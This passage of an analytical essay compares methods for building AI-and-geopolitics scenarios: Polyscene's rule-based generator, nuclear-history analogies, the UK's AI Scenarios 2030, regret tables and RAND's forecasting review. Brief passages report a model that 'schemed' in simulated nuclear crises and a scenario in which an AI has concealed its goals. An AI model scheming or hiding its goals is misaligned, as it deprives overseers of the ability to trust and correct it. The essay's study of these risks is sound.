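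Their geopolitical example covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It has 65 kinds of action, based on a standard classification of political events in the news. Each of the 15 pairs of countries is neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. Most actions move a pair one step along this scale or change a tie such as an alliance, a trade partnership or a set of sanctions. An outcome is a list of the pairs that are at war at the end. Abdelwahed and colleagues set a limit of five events, so very few of the 2¹⁵ (32,768) theoretically possible outcomes can be reached.

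The program rejects any sequence of events that breaks one of its rules. These are some of the main ones:

- **Motive:** Each action must serve its country's aims, answer another country's action, or prepare for something that does.
- **Connection:** After the first action, each one must follow from, answer or undo an earlier one.
- **Escalation:** A country can take the most extreme actions, such as a military attack, only if one of the two has already coerced the other, for example with threats or sanctions.
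- **Strangers:** A country can't coerce another with which it has no ties and no earlier dealings.
- **Relevance:** At least one trade partnership or economy must end up different, because the imagined client is an organisation that trades with all six countries.

The links between variables come from these conditions and effects. Polyscene's example has no AI variables, but a team could add them. For example, the action "restrict chips" could require tense relations and leave the other country short of chips, and "steal a model" could require a country to be short of chips. The software could then produce a story in which export controls lead to espionage, even though nobody entered that link. The team would still have to think of theft as a possible response.

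### Removing a rule

Abdelwahed and colleagues also apply Polyscene to a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, which is small enough to check by hand. It has five possible events: war breaks out between Israel and Egypt, the United States resupplies Israel, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the American economy grows. Some events depend on others. For instance, the embargo has to follow the resupply, and growth has to follow the split.

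With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. The rules allow only two of them. In one, war leads to the resupply and then to the embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

Under one of the rules, an event nobody chooses, such as the outbreak of war or the split, must lead to a later action by somebody. Without that rule, three more sequences pass. They contain the war, the split and the growth in different orders, and all end with a divided cartel and a region at war. Polyscene would therefore return three scenarios instead of two, and in the new one a war breaks out and nobody responds.

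The result also depends on how many events the program allows. With four, it can reach the same ending even with the rule in force, because there is room for the United States to resupply Israel. So if the program finds no scenario for an outcome, the outcome may be inconsistent with the rules, or it may only need more events than the limit allows.

Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the effect of removing rules in the geopolitical example but don't measure it. They say that without data on ties and on how extreme each action is, the escalation and stranger rules couldn't work, and a country could suddenly attack another with which it had no relationship. Removing only the escalation rule might have changed little, because a separate condition already requires a country to mass forces, which counts as coercion, before it attacks a country it isn't at war with. The escalation rule would matter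 more if troops were already in place when the story began, as Russia's were near Ukraine in the autumn of 2021.

### Eight outcomes and three real wars

The geopolitical example starts on 1 January 2021. The program reads relations between the countries from the previous week's news, supplemented by tables of alliances, sanctions and other lasting ties. It took 8.4 seconds on a laptop to find eight outcomes, which Abdelwahed and colleagues compared with events up to 1 January 2026:

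| Wars at the end | Who attacks in the story | Did these wars happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Israel | Yes |
| Iran–US | Iran | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine | Iran | No |
| Russia–US | US | No |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia | Yes |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran attacks Ukraine, US attacks Iran | Only Iran–US |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | Iran attacks Israel, US attacks Iran | Both |
| Iran–US and Russia–US | US attacks both | Only Iran–US |

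Of the fifteen pairs of countries, five fight in at least one scenario. Three of those five actually went to war, and none of the other ten did. This counts a conflict as a war if each side struck the other's forces or territory. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time.

However, much of this success comes from the starting data, in which seven pairs were classed as hostile or tense. All three wars were between pairs in that group. Polyscene left two of the seven at peace, Russia–Israel and China–US, and neither pair fought. Ruling out two of the seven at random would have done equally well 29% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars, although its starting data date from before 2021. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

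The stories are less accurate than the list of wars. In the scenario with only an Iran–US war, Iran attacks first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then retaliated. In the Russia–Ukraine story, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, but Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. Polyscene keeps the first story it finds for each outcome, which needn't be the most believable one. This might not matter to a planner who only wants to know which wars to prepare for, but it would mislead one looking for early warning signs.

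The absence of any war involving China is a bigger concern for a team studying AI. Abdelwahed and colleagues say that a higher limit on events would allow wars between more of the pairs. But Russia and the United States also start out tense, and they can reach war in four events. Other parts of the model, perhaps the countries' motives or trade ties, must therefore also help explain why China and the United States never fight. A team that added AI to the model would need to find out which parts, because AI might change them.

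The program finds five outcomes with a limit of four events, eight with five, nine with six and 11 with seven. The seven-event set includes simultaneous Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars, which happened in June 2025 but are absent from the five-event set. Longer stories take more time and memory to find, partly because the program has to search through different orders of the same events.

### Moves that nobody listed

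Polyscene can't return an event that its authors left out. In a second example, its scenarios for shipping through the Panama Canal missed the shipping company Maersk's decision to move some cargo across Panama by rail during the drought, because the model has no railway. A player in a game could have proposed the railway, and the facilitator could have decided whether it would work. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* gave its authors a similar chance to see moves they hadn't thought of.

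A game's outcome depends partly on the facilitator's judgment. Another facilitator might have ruled that the chip ban in Paris had no effect on Taiwan, and nobody can replay that game with the same people and a different ruling. Anyone with Polyscene's model, however, can change one rule, run the model again and see which scenarios appear or disappear. The two methods could work well together. A team could run a few games, add the players' unexpected moves to the planner's list of actions, and use the software to search for what else those moves make possible.

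### What the counts mean

The share of games or scenarios with some outcome is not the probability of that outcome. In Polyscene's results, a war between Iran and Ukraine appears in two of the eight scenarios, and a war between Russia and Ukraine in only one. The first never happened, while the second became the largest war in Europe since 1945. The shares also depend on the limit. When it is four events, each of the five wars appears in exactly one of five scenarios.

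Another problem with games is the small number of runs. An outcome with a 30% chance in each run would fail to appear in six independent runs about 12% of the time, and one with a 5% chance would fail to appear in 43 runs about 11% of the time. More runs would give a better estimate of how often such players, under such rules, produce an outcome, but not of how often real governments would.

AI models can play far more games than people can. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models in charge of fictional states in nuclear crises, suggests using them for thousands of games across varied scenarios. But the models played differently. Claude managed escalation much as a sophisticated human might, GPT tended towards wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. The number of simulated crises that ended in nuclear war would therefore depend partly on which company's model researchers used.

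## What history adds: the case of atomic technology

Games and planning models rely on assumptions about how states behave, and most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from the past. The moderator in Paris, for example, relied on an idea of how states behave under pressure when ruling that a chip ban made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) use the atomic bomb to argue that nobody can work out what a technology will do without also working out what kind of world it will arrive in.

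Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine a forecaster in the 1930s who learns from physicists that an atomic bomb is possible. The forecaster might have learned from physics alone how destructive the bomb would be, but not that the United States would use it at the end of a world war or that a Cold War would follow. They think a forecaster who also followed politics might have had a chance of foreseeing these events, but they doubt that even someone who knew about the bomb in 1943 could have foreseen the Cold War.

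| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1934 | Leo Szilard patents the idea of a nuclear chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of uranium, in Berlin |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein warns President Roosevelt that Germany may be exploring atomic weapons |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb, ten weeks after Germany's surrender |
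| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its own bomb |
| Early 1950s | Both countries pursue the far more powerful hydrogen bomb |

Fear of a German bomb started the American effort, but Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and the United States used it against Japan. The political situation changed while the technology was still being developed.

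The physics was also harder to foresee than this story implies. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the discovery "totally unexpected". Before December 1938, a forecaster could have known about Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, but not that uranium would sustain one.

### If someone had recognised fission in 1934

Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if several countries had built atomic bombs in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression. Germany or Japan might have used them for conquest, or fear of the bombs might have prevented the Second World War. They leave the answer open, which is sensible because their premise requires a great deal of physics to have been discovered earlier. The neutron, which splits uranium, was discovered only in 1932.

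A much smaller change would be enough. According to Holden's *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, physicists first split uranium in 1934 without realising it. A paper suggesting the right explanation appeared almost immediately, but nobody took it seriously, including its author. A scenario could have one laboratory take the paper seriously and confirm fission in December 1934, four years before this actually happened.

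The date of the bomb then depends on when a government decides to pay for it. The Manhattan Project, the full-scale American programme, took just under three years, from August 1942 to July 1945. Applying that figure to three possible starting dates gives:

| Full-scale programme starts (illustrative) | First bomb | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| At once, in December 1934 | November 1937 | Japan is invading China, and Germany is rearming |
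| After the same delay as in reality | July 1941 | Germany has just invaded the Soviet Union, and the United States is neutral |
| When war begins in Europe | August 1942 | Germany controls most of Europe, and the United States is at war |

The top row is surely too early, because it depends on a government in the Depression matching American industry in wartime. The likely owner of the bomb also changes, because in 1934 Enrico Fermi, whose group ran the early uranium experiments, was still in Rome, and Hahn's colleague Lise Meitner was still in Berlin. Both left in 1938, and Fermi later worked on the American bomb.

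The war helped to set the time from discovery to weapon, so a forecaster could not have looked it up as a fact of physics and then placed it against a political background. This is a problem for the procedure that Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend, in which a team writes one set of scenarios for AI and another for its context, then "injects" the first into the second. If a team has already decided that automated AI R&D arrives in 2028, and injects this into a world where China is blockading Taiwan, the blockade would cut off the chips and the team would have to go back and change the date. Virmajoki and Laakkonen say that technology and context shape each other, but their only worked example, a two-by-two grid about AI and interdisciplinary research in universities, hardly raises this difficulty.

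### Four ways to use the past

History can supply a scenario's *starting conditions*. This requires accurate facts but no analogy. Any scenario that begins in 2027, for example, starts with most advanced chips coming from Taiwan. An author who leaves this out will get the effects of a blockade of Taiwan wrong, even if the rest of the model is good.

Past cases can also be *evidence for a causal link*. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with similar protection. This counts against Amadori and colleagues' assumption that state-level security would stop a follower from copying the leader.

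The Baruch Plan of 1946 bears on another link, between a country's position in the race and its willingness to sign a treaty. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. In a study covered by Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, China signs because it is behind. Both outcomes make sense if the terms matter more than the position, since *AI 2040* offers China an enforced tie and the Baruch Plan seemed to offer the Soviet Union permanent second place. But Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study is also in the review, point to other causes as well, including secrecy, worries about sovereignty, American domestic politics and the emerging Cold War. A single case with at least five possible causes can suggest that a country's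 position affects its willingness to sign, but can't establish it.

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in comparable cases, so estimating one requires many cases. An AI investment crash might hurt American laboratories, which depend on private money, more than state-backed Chinese ones, so scenario writers might want to know how likely a crash is. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) lists seven bubbles and crashes, from the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s to mortgage securities in 2008. The list includes only booms that ended badly, so using it alone would give a crash rate of 100%. If a search found, say, 14 similar booms that ended gently, the rate would be 7 out of 21, or a third. Finding the forgotten cases and deciding which are similar takes most of the effort.

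*Path dependence* means that earlier choices limit later ones. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when serious people discussed giving up national control of the bomb. Once both superpowers had arsenals, that option was much harder to revive. Publishing an AI model's weights closes off options more abruptly. A treaty signed in 2028 could restrict future models, but it couldn't recall one that thousands of people had downloaded in 2027. A scenario that includes both a treaty and powerful open-weight models therefore needs to specify which came first.

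### Putting historical research into the method

Bradfield and colleagues want to change *intuitive logics*, the standard procedure behind the two-axis grid. The procedure starts with a brainstorm of driving forces, often more than 200, which the team then groups into clusters. History enters mainly through "predetermined elements", things that won't change, such as the number of teenagers a decade from now, all of whom are already alive. Bradfield and colleagues think a team learns more from past changes, especially those that surprised people.

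They therefore expand the brainstorming stage into a cycle:

1. The team lists its initial driving forces.
2. It asks what it knows for certain, what it doesn't know and what it has missed, which gives it a research agenda.
3. It studies major turning points, including what people expected at the time and why they were wrong. Counterfactuals help to show which causes mattered, and interviews or a Delphi panel can add other views.
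4. It reviews the findings and does more research if it needs to. Only then does it cluster the forces.

A team working on AI could start with the trade détente of early 2026, during which Washington shelved some technology curbs. *AI 2027* did not predict this. The team would ask what *AI 2027* assumed about American policy, and whether the curbs would have gone ahead without the détente. If they would have, the model needs a link from trade relations to chip policy, but otherwise it may not need one.

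Bradfield and colleagues welcome disagreement about the past, because people who disagree about why something happened often expect different things to happen next. They also say history has no predictive power. That is true of starting conditions and causal clues, but too strong for base rates, which are weak predictions. If the record shows that a third of similar booms crashed, a scenario writer who gives an AI crash a 2% chance should know that.

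Their article is a proposal and reports no trial. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a test, a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. Twelve people, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, formed two groups. Each group received a scenario in which AI had made the world of 2045 flourish, and had to explain how this came about. Over lunch they heard three historical case studies about machines that displaced workers, booms and busts around new technologies, and monopolies. Then they revised their explanations.

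In the morning, the groups mostly criticized the scenarios. In the afternoon, they discussed broader questions, such as whether institutions built in the 20th century would need reworking. Lempert and colleagues think the historical case studies helped, but every participant heard them, and people may well think more broadly after spending a morning raising objections. They recommend comparing workshops with and without the case studies, which would be a better test.

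During an afternoon of comparisons with railways and the telegraph, however, one group concluded that AI would be less transformational than some people expect. The group may be right, but the comparisons could have led it to that view regardless of how AI develops. The workshop also added history to finished scenarios, whereas Bradfield and colleagues want people to consider history before they write any.

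### Does AI move too fast for analogies?

The Centre for Future Generations says that unprecedented rates of progress, AI's growing role in its own development, and uncertain politics "limit the utility of historical analogies". Nuclear governance developed slowly by comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, was founded 12 years after the first bomb test, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 11 years after that. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that AI may not allow the decades that the nuclear regime took to build.

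Self-improvement is the deeper difficulty for the nuclear comparison. In *AI 2027*, AI systems speed up AI research, but owning atomic bombs didn't help physicists design better ones faster. Nuclear history therefore can't show how governments behave when a rival's lead might double in a month.

The objection is strong against base rates for how long things take, such as negotiating a treaty or catching up with a rival. It doesn't apply to starting conditions, since faster progress doesn't change where Taiwan's factories are. Faster progress makes path dependence more important, because a government that moves slowly has less time to undo a mistake. The objection partly weakens evidence about causal links. Fear of a rival's lead probably affects presidents much as it did in 1939, as long as people are still making the decisions. The Centre itself uses history this way when it argues that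 Taiwan's chip industry has helped to deter war.

### Learning from a comparison that fails

Virmajoki and Laakkonen's table comparing atomic technology with AI lists five parallels, including rapid progress and both civilian and military uses, but no differences. Hatz's review finds plenty in the literature, and two other papers explain some of them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials that fission requires with AI models that spread cheaply after release. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares the incentives to build each technology and how easily outsiders can observe it. Four differences matter most for geopolitical scenarios:

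| | Atomic weapons | AI | Consequence for a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | States took control early | Mostly private companies | A government may not control its country's best AI |
| **Copying** | Needs rare materials and large plants | Cheap once the weights are out | One leak can wipe out a lead |
| **Commercial use** | Little economic reason to build them | Uses across the economy | Restraint costs growth as well as military power |
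| **Visibility** | Inspectors can check facilities and materials | Software is hard to observe, large computing clusters less so | Each side may race because it can't see that the other has stopped |

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect but uses it anyway, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those shared intuitions make the comparison useful in a speech, but they call for caution in scenario work, because people are less likely to question intuitions that everyone shares.

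Hatz replies to the critics that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI", for example, have led researchers to look at controlling chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers, instead of inspecting software. Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that governance on the nuclear model may suit AI if it could cause serious, widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Vermeer considers genetic engineering a better model if AI is dangerous but easy to get.

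A scenario team can vary these conditions and choose historical precedents that match them. Nuclear history is a reasonable guide to what a treaty would need in the worlds on the Council on Foreign Relations grid where only two or three actors can build frontier AI, but a poor guide in those where dozens can.

But AI differs from atomic weapons in all four ways, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters most. Comparisons with other weapons help. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that chemical and biological weapons have limited strategic value and that states reached agreements on both, although only the chemical treaty has inspections. States were therefore able to agree on a weapon that was hard to monitor when it was also of little use. Nuclear weapons are far more valuable to their owners, but inspectors have something physical to check.

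AI has both commercial and military value and is hard to see, a combination that none of the three older technologies had. In another study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become manageable if governments prepare for it and focus on chips. A scenario in which the United States and China sign a treaty in 2029 should therefore include those preparations in 2027 and 2028, or explain why the two governments would sign without them.

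## Using a scenario set to test policies: the UK government scenarios and RAND's review

In a *policy stress test*, officials ask whether a proposed policy would still work in each of several scenarios. The Government Office for Science, which is headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The document gives British officials five scenarios for such tests, with instructions for using them.

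These scenarios are easy to confuse with the five in the Office's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which also look ahead to 2030. The Office developed those five with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published them in April 2025. It started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, and used morphological analysis to cut the 32 possible combinations to 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

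For the new set, the Office treated job losses and AI adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six. It scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The Office says it used the same method again, but it describes only the elimination from 2023. It rewrote the old scenarios using new evidence, merged two of them and added one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

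| Scenario | AI capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than in 2026. The scores are approximate and differ in places from the Office's charts. For example, the chart for Augmented Growth shows cooperation at about 4.

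### How the scenarios link AI and geopolitics

Two of the six variables are geopolitical. Distribution includes which countries can build frontier AI, and global cooperation covers international agreements, conflict and supply chains. In an appendix, the Government Office for Science describes in words how the variables affect one another, without saying how strong each effect is or when it would occur. For instance, more capable AI tends to drive arms races, and poor cooperation weakens security because countries don't agree on safety standards.

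In the stories, AI and geopolitics affect each other. In Take-Off, even a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattacks, so governments rush. They dismiss safety concerns and give control of critical systems to an AI that has concealed its goals. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and slows AI progress after 2028. The appendix's tables of links omit this effect of conflict on AI progress, and even pair low cooperation with higher capability. The Office describes a full feedback loop only in its outlook to 2040 for Take-Off, where competition over supply chains could lead to a wider conflict that slows AI and narrows the leader's advantage.

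The cooperation score combines agreements, conflict and supply chains, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more conflict. Open Frontier scores 2 and includes a conflict in East Asia. Transformation Economy scores 1, the minimum, but describes dependence on American technology and weak bargaining power in trade, with no war or disrupted supply chain. A defence ministry that chose Transformation Economy for its low score would prepare for the wrong problem.

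The Office acknowledges that powerful AI could drive an arms race but "could also mobilise cooperation". However, none of its five scenarios combines the most capable AI with high cooperation.

The Office also says it left British government policy out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them. Yet in Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, have already agreed on shared safety standards, so officials can't use that scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement.

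### What officials do with them

The Office recommends three kinds of exercise. In *backcasting*, a team chooses the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, the team asks which features of each scenario would help or hinder a policy, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now. It also looks for actions that are useful in several scenarios. In the third, the team adds a shock, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. One suggested shock is that every country supports global safety standards, which a team could use to add the missing combination of very capable AI and high cooperation.

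Officials should also ask whether their proposal makes some of the scenarios more likely, because a stress test otherwise treats the scenarios as fixed.

The health department narrowed the set by assuming that AI would be highly capable, which left only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that health services need to know how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. It extended each scenario further into the future, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible. But narrowing the set also removed Open Frontier, in which AI-enabled cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure, and hospitals could suffer from such attacks even if AI progress slows.

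### Regret, and how a missing scenario changes the advice

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result any of the available policies would have achieved there. A team that doesn't want to give its scenarios probabilities can choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this illustrative table, higher scores are better and the regrets are in brackets:

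| Policy (illustrative) | Fast AI, hostile race | Fast AI, cooperation | Slow AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 8 (0) | 2 (5) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Negotiation | 3 (5) | 7 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 |
| Mixed policy | 6 (2) | 5 (2) | 5 (0) | **2** |

The mixed policy is the most robust of the three because it is never more than two points behind the best one, even though it isn't the best choice in either of the fast scenarios.

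Now suppose the team believes that fast AI always causes an arms race, and removes the second scenario as inconsistent. Strict controls then have no regret in either remaining scenario, while the largest regret is still 2 for the mixed policy and 5 for negotiation. The advice changes from the mixed policy to strict controls, although no score has changed. If the team is wrong about how AI affects geopolitics and governments turn out to be willing to cooperate, strict controls will score 2, where negotiation would have scored 7.

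Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds an ambitious treaty that scores 1, 12 and 5. The best score in the second scenario is now 12, so the largest regrets become 10 for strict controls, 5 for negotiation, 7 for the mixed policy and 7 for the treaty. Adding the treaty makes negotiation beat the mixed policy, even though the team doesn't choose the treaty.

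The likelihood of each scenario still matters. With the original three policies, the mixed policy has the highest *average* score only if neither fast scenario is more than one and a half times as likely as the other. A team that thinks a hostile race is twice as likely as cooperation would do better on average with strict controls. It might still prefer the mixed policy to guard against a bad result, but it should know how much average score it is giving up.

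Regret also doesn't measure how good each scenario is overall. If cooperation made the world so much better that all three policies scored ten points more in the second scenario, the regrets would stay the same. This doesn't matter as long as the policy has no effect on which scenario happens. But strict controls might turn a world that was ready to cooperate into a hostile race. They would then score 8, where negotiation would have scored 17, and the table would show no regret. A British health official can reasonably take relations between the United States and China as given, but officials in Washington and Beijing can't, because their own policies affect those relations.

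### Forecasts that change what they predict

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, suggests asking conditional questions instead. In its example, a forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a government little help in judging whether a particular action would change that chance. It would be more useful to know how the forecast changes with different levels of investment or kinds of diplomacy. For the regret table, this would mean estimating the chance of a hostile race separately for each policy.

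Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. RAND's example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. Forecasts of AGI could likewise attract money and speed up AI development, or alarm regulators and slow it down.

Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose a US–China crisis over AI has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points in a published forecast lead to precautions that reduce the chance by 5 points. Publishing a forecast of 60% would reduce the chance to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would remain correct after publication, because the precautions would then reduce the chance by 20 points. If the forecast made both sides arm instead, the chance might start at 20% and rise by 5 points for every 10 in the forecast.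 Again, only a forecast of 40% would remain correct, but publishing it would have doubled the chance of a crisis.

This makes it hard to grade a forecast by whether the predicted crisis happened, because the warning itself may have helped to prevent or cause it.

Validation of AGI forecasts is weak. AGI had not arrived when RAND published its review, so nobody could yet tell which forecasters were good at predicting it. The review cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from earlier predictions that had failed. The review also found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential forecasting models.

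The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but it reports that language models from three leading AI developers (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text. The researchers planned the work, checked the drafts, and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. They saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction. Their checks should have caught most false statements, but an argument that all three models left out is harder to notice.

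### What Todd's scoring means for the slow scenarios

Some AI forecasts with nearer dates can already be checked. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what had happened. These are some of the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
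| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
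| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a problem for anyone building joint scenarios, because the best forecasters of geopolitics may be among the worst forecasters of AI. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress has been somewhat slower than in that scenario.

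Many of these misses have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Todd also treated progress on test scores as too linear, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. Scenario writers who now bring all their dates forward could therefore overcorrect, especially if their sources have already adjusted.

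AI progress slows in two of the five British scenarios. In Slow Burn, the causes are mainly technical, including limits on computing power, data and current designs, so Todd's findings count against it. In Open Frontier, progress slows partly because of a geopolitical conflict. Repeated underestimates of technical progress are weak evidence about the chance of such a conflict, so a team that dropped both scenarios because "AI keeps beating forecasts" would overlook a political risk.

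Recent AI results in mathematics already cast doubt on the slow scenarios. The Government Office for Science lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples of fields where AI outperforms experts in 2030 in its slow trajectory, and adds mathematics only in the middle one. Three months after publication, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd reports. The Office's lists are only examples, but its slow trajectory also describes AI in 2030 as still "limited at producing novel insights".

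The fast end of the set also needs attention. No scenario is faster than Take-Off, in which AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, two years after the AI Futures Project's date for AI that can replace human researchers.

Bringing the AI dates forward also affects the politics. For example, a scenario written in mid-2026 might have dangerous AI arriving in mid-2030 and a treaty that takes three years to negotiate, so the treaty is ready a year early. If AI progress is 1.5 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in about two years and eight months, and the treaty is four months late. An author who changes only the AI date will be left with a scenario in which the treaty still works even though it comes too late.

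The bottom row of the table points to another gap in the British scenarios. AI capabilities rose faster than expected, while effects on the wider economy stayed small, as most forecasters had predicted. None of the five scenarios combines at least moderate capability with low adoption, although the Office acknowledges that this could happen. That combination could be geopolitically dangerous. RAND's review notes that outsiders may see little of the change if capabilities improve quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly. A rival government might then have to guess how far behind it was.

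### When to revise a plan

RAND's review recommends deciding in advance which observations would make a government reconsider its plans. Two of its examples are AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first could come soon, since two months after the review the Government Office for Science cited early signs that the length of software tasks AI can complete could rise to several weeks.

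Elsewhere, the review warns against treating such thresholds as automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams, and tests meant to last for years have become too easy for it, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Governments can follow both pieces of advice if crossing a threshold prompts them to reconsider policy without committing them to a set response. RAND also suggests basing security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, even before their release, and labour policy more on observed changes in jobs and wages. But it wants governments to prepare for unemployment earlier, because retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to build.

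The review's indicators all concern AI, its economic effects or its funding. The review does not cover comparisons of national strategies, so a team that also models geopolitics would need to add political indicators. For example, the team should give more weight to scenarios with cooperation if the United States and China both let inspectors into their data centres before AI automates half of AI research, and more weight to a race if the automation comes first and talks have stopped.

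### Testing whether scenarios improve decisions

The Office reports that government departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and that they are in regular demand. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the departments made better decisions, because people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a randomised trial by METR, cited in RAND's review, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

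A government could test its scenarios in a similar way. It could randomly assign some policy teams to a stress test using the scenarios and others to an ordinary review of the same length, so that extra thinking time couldn't explain any difference in results. A year later, assessors who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios could check which problems each team had anticipated and how much it had cost to fix the ones it missed.
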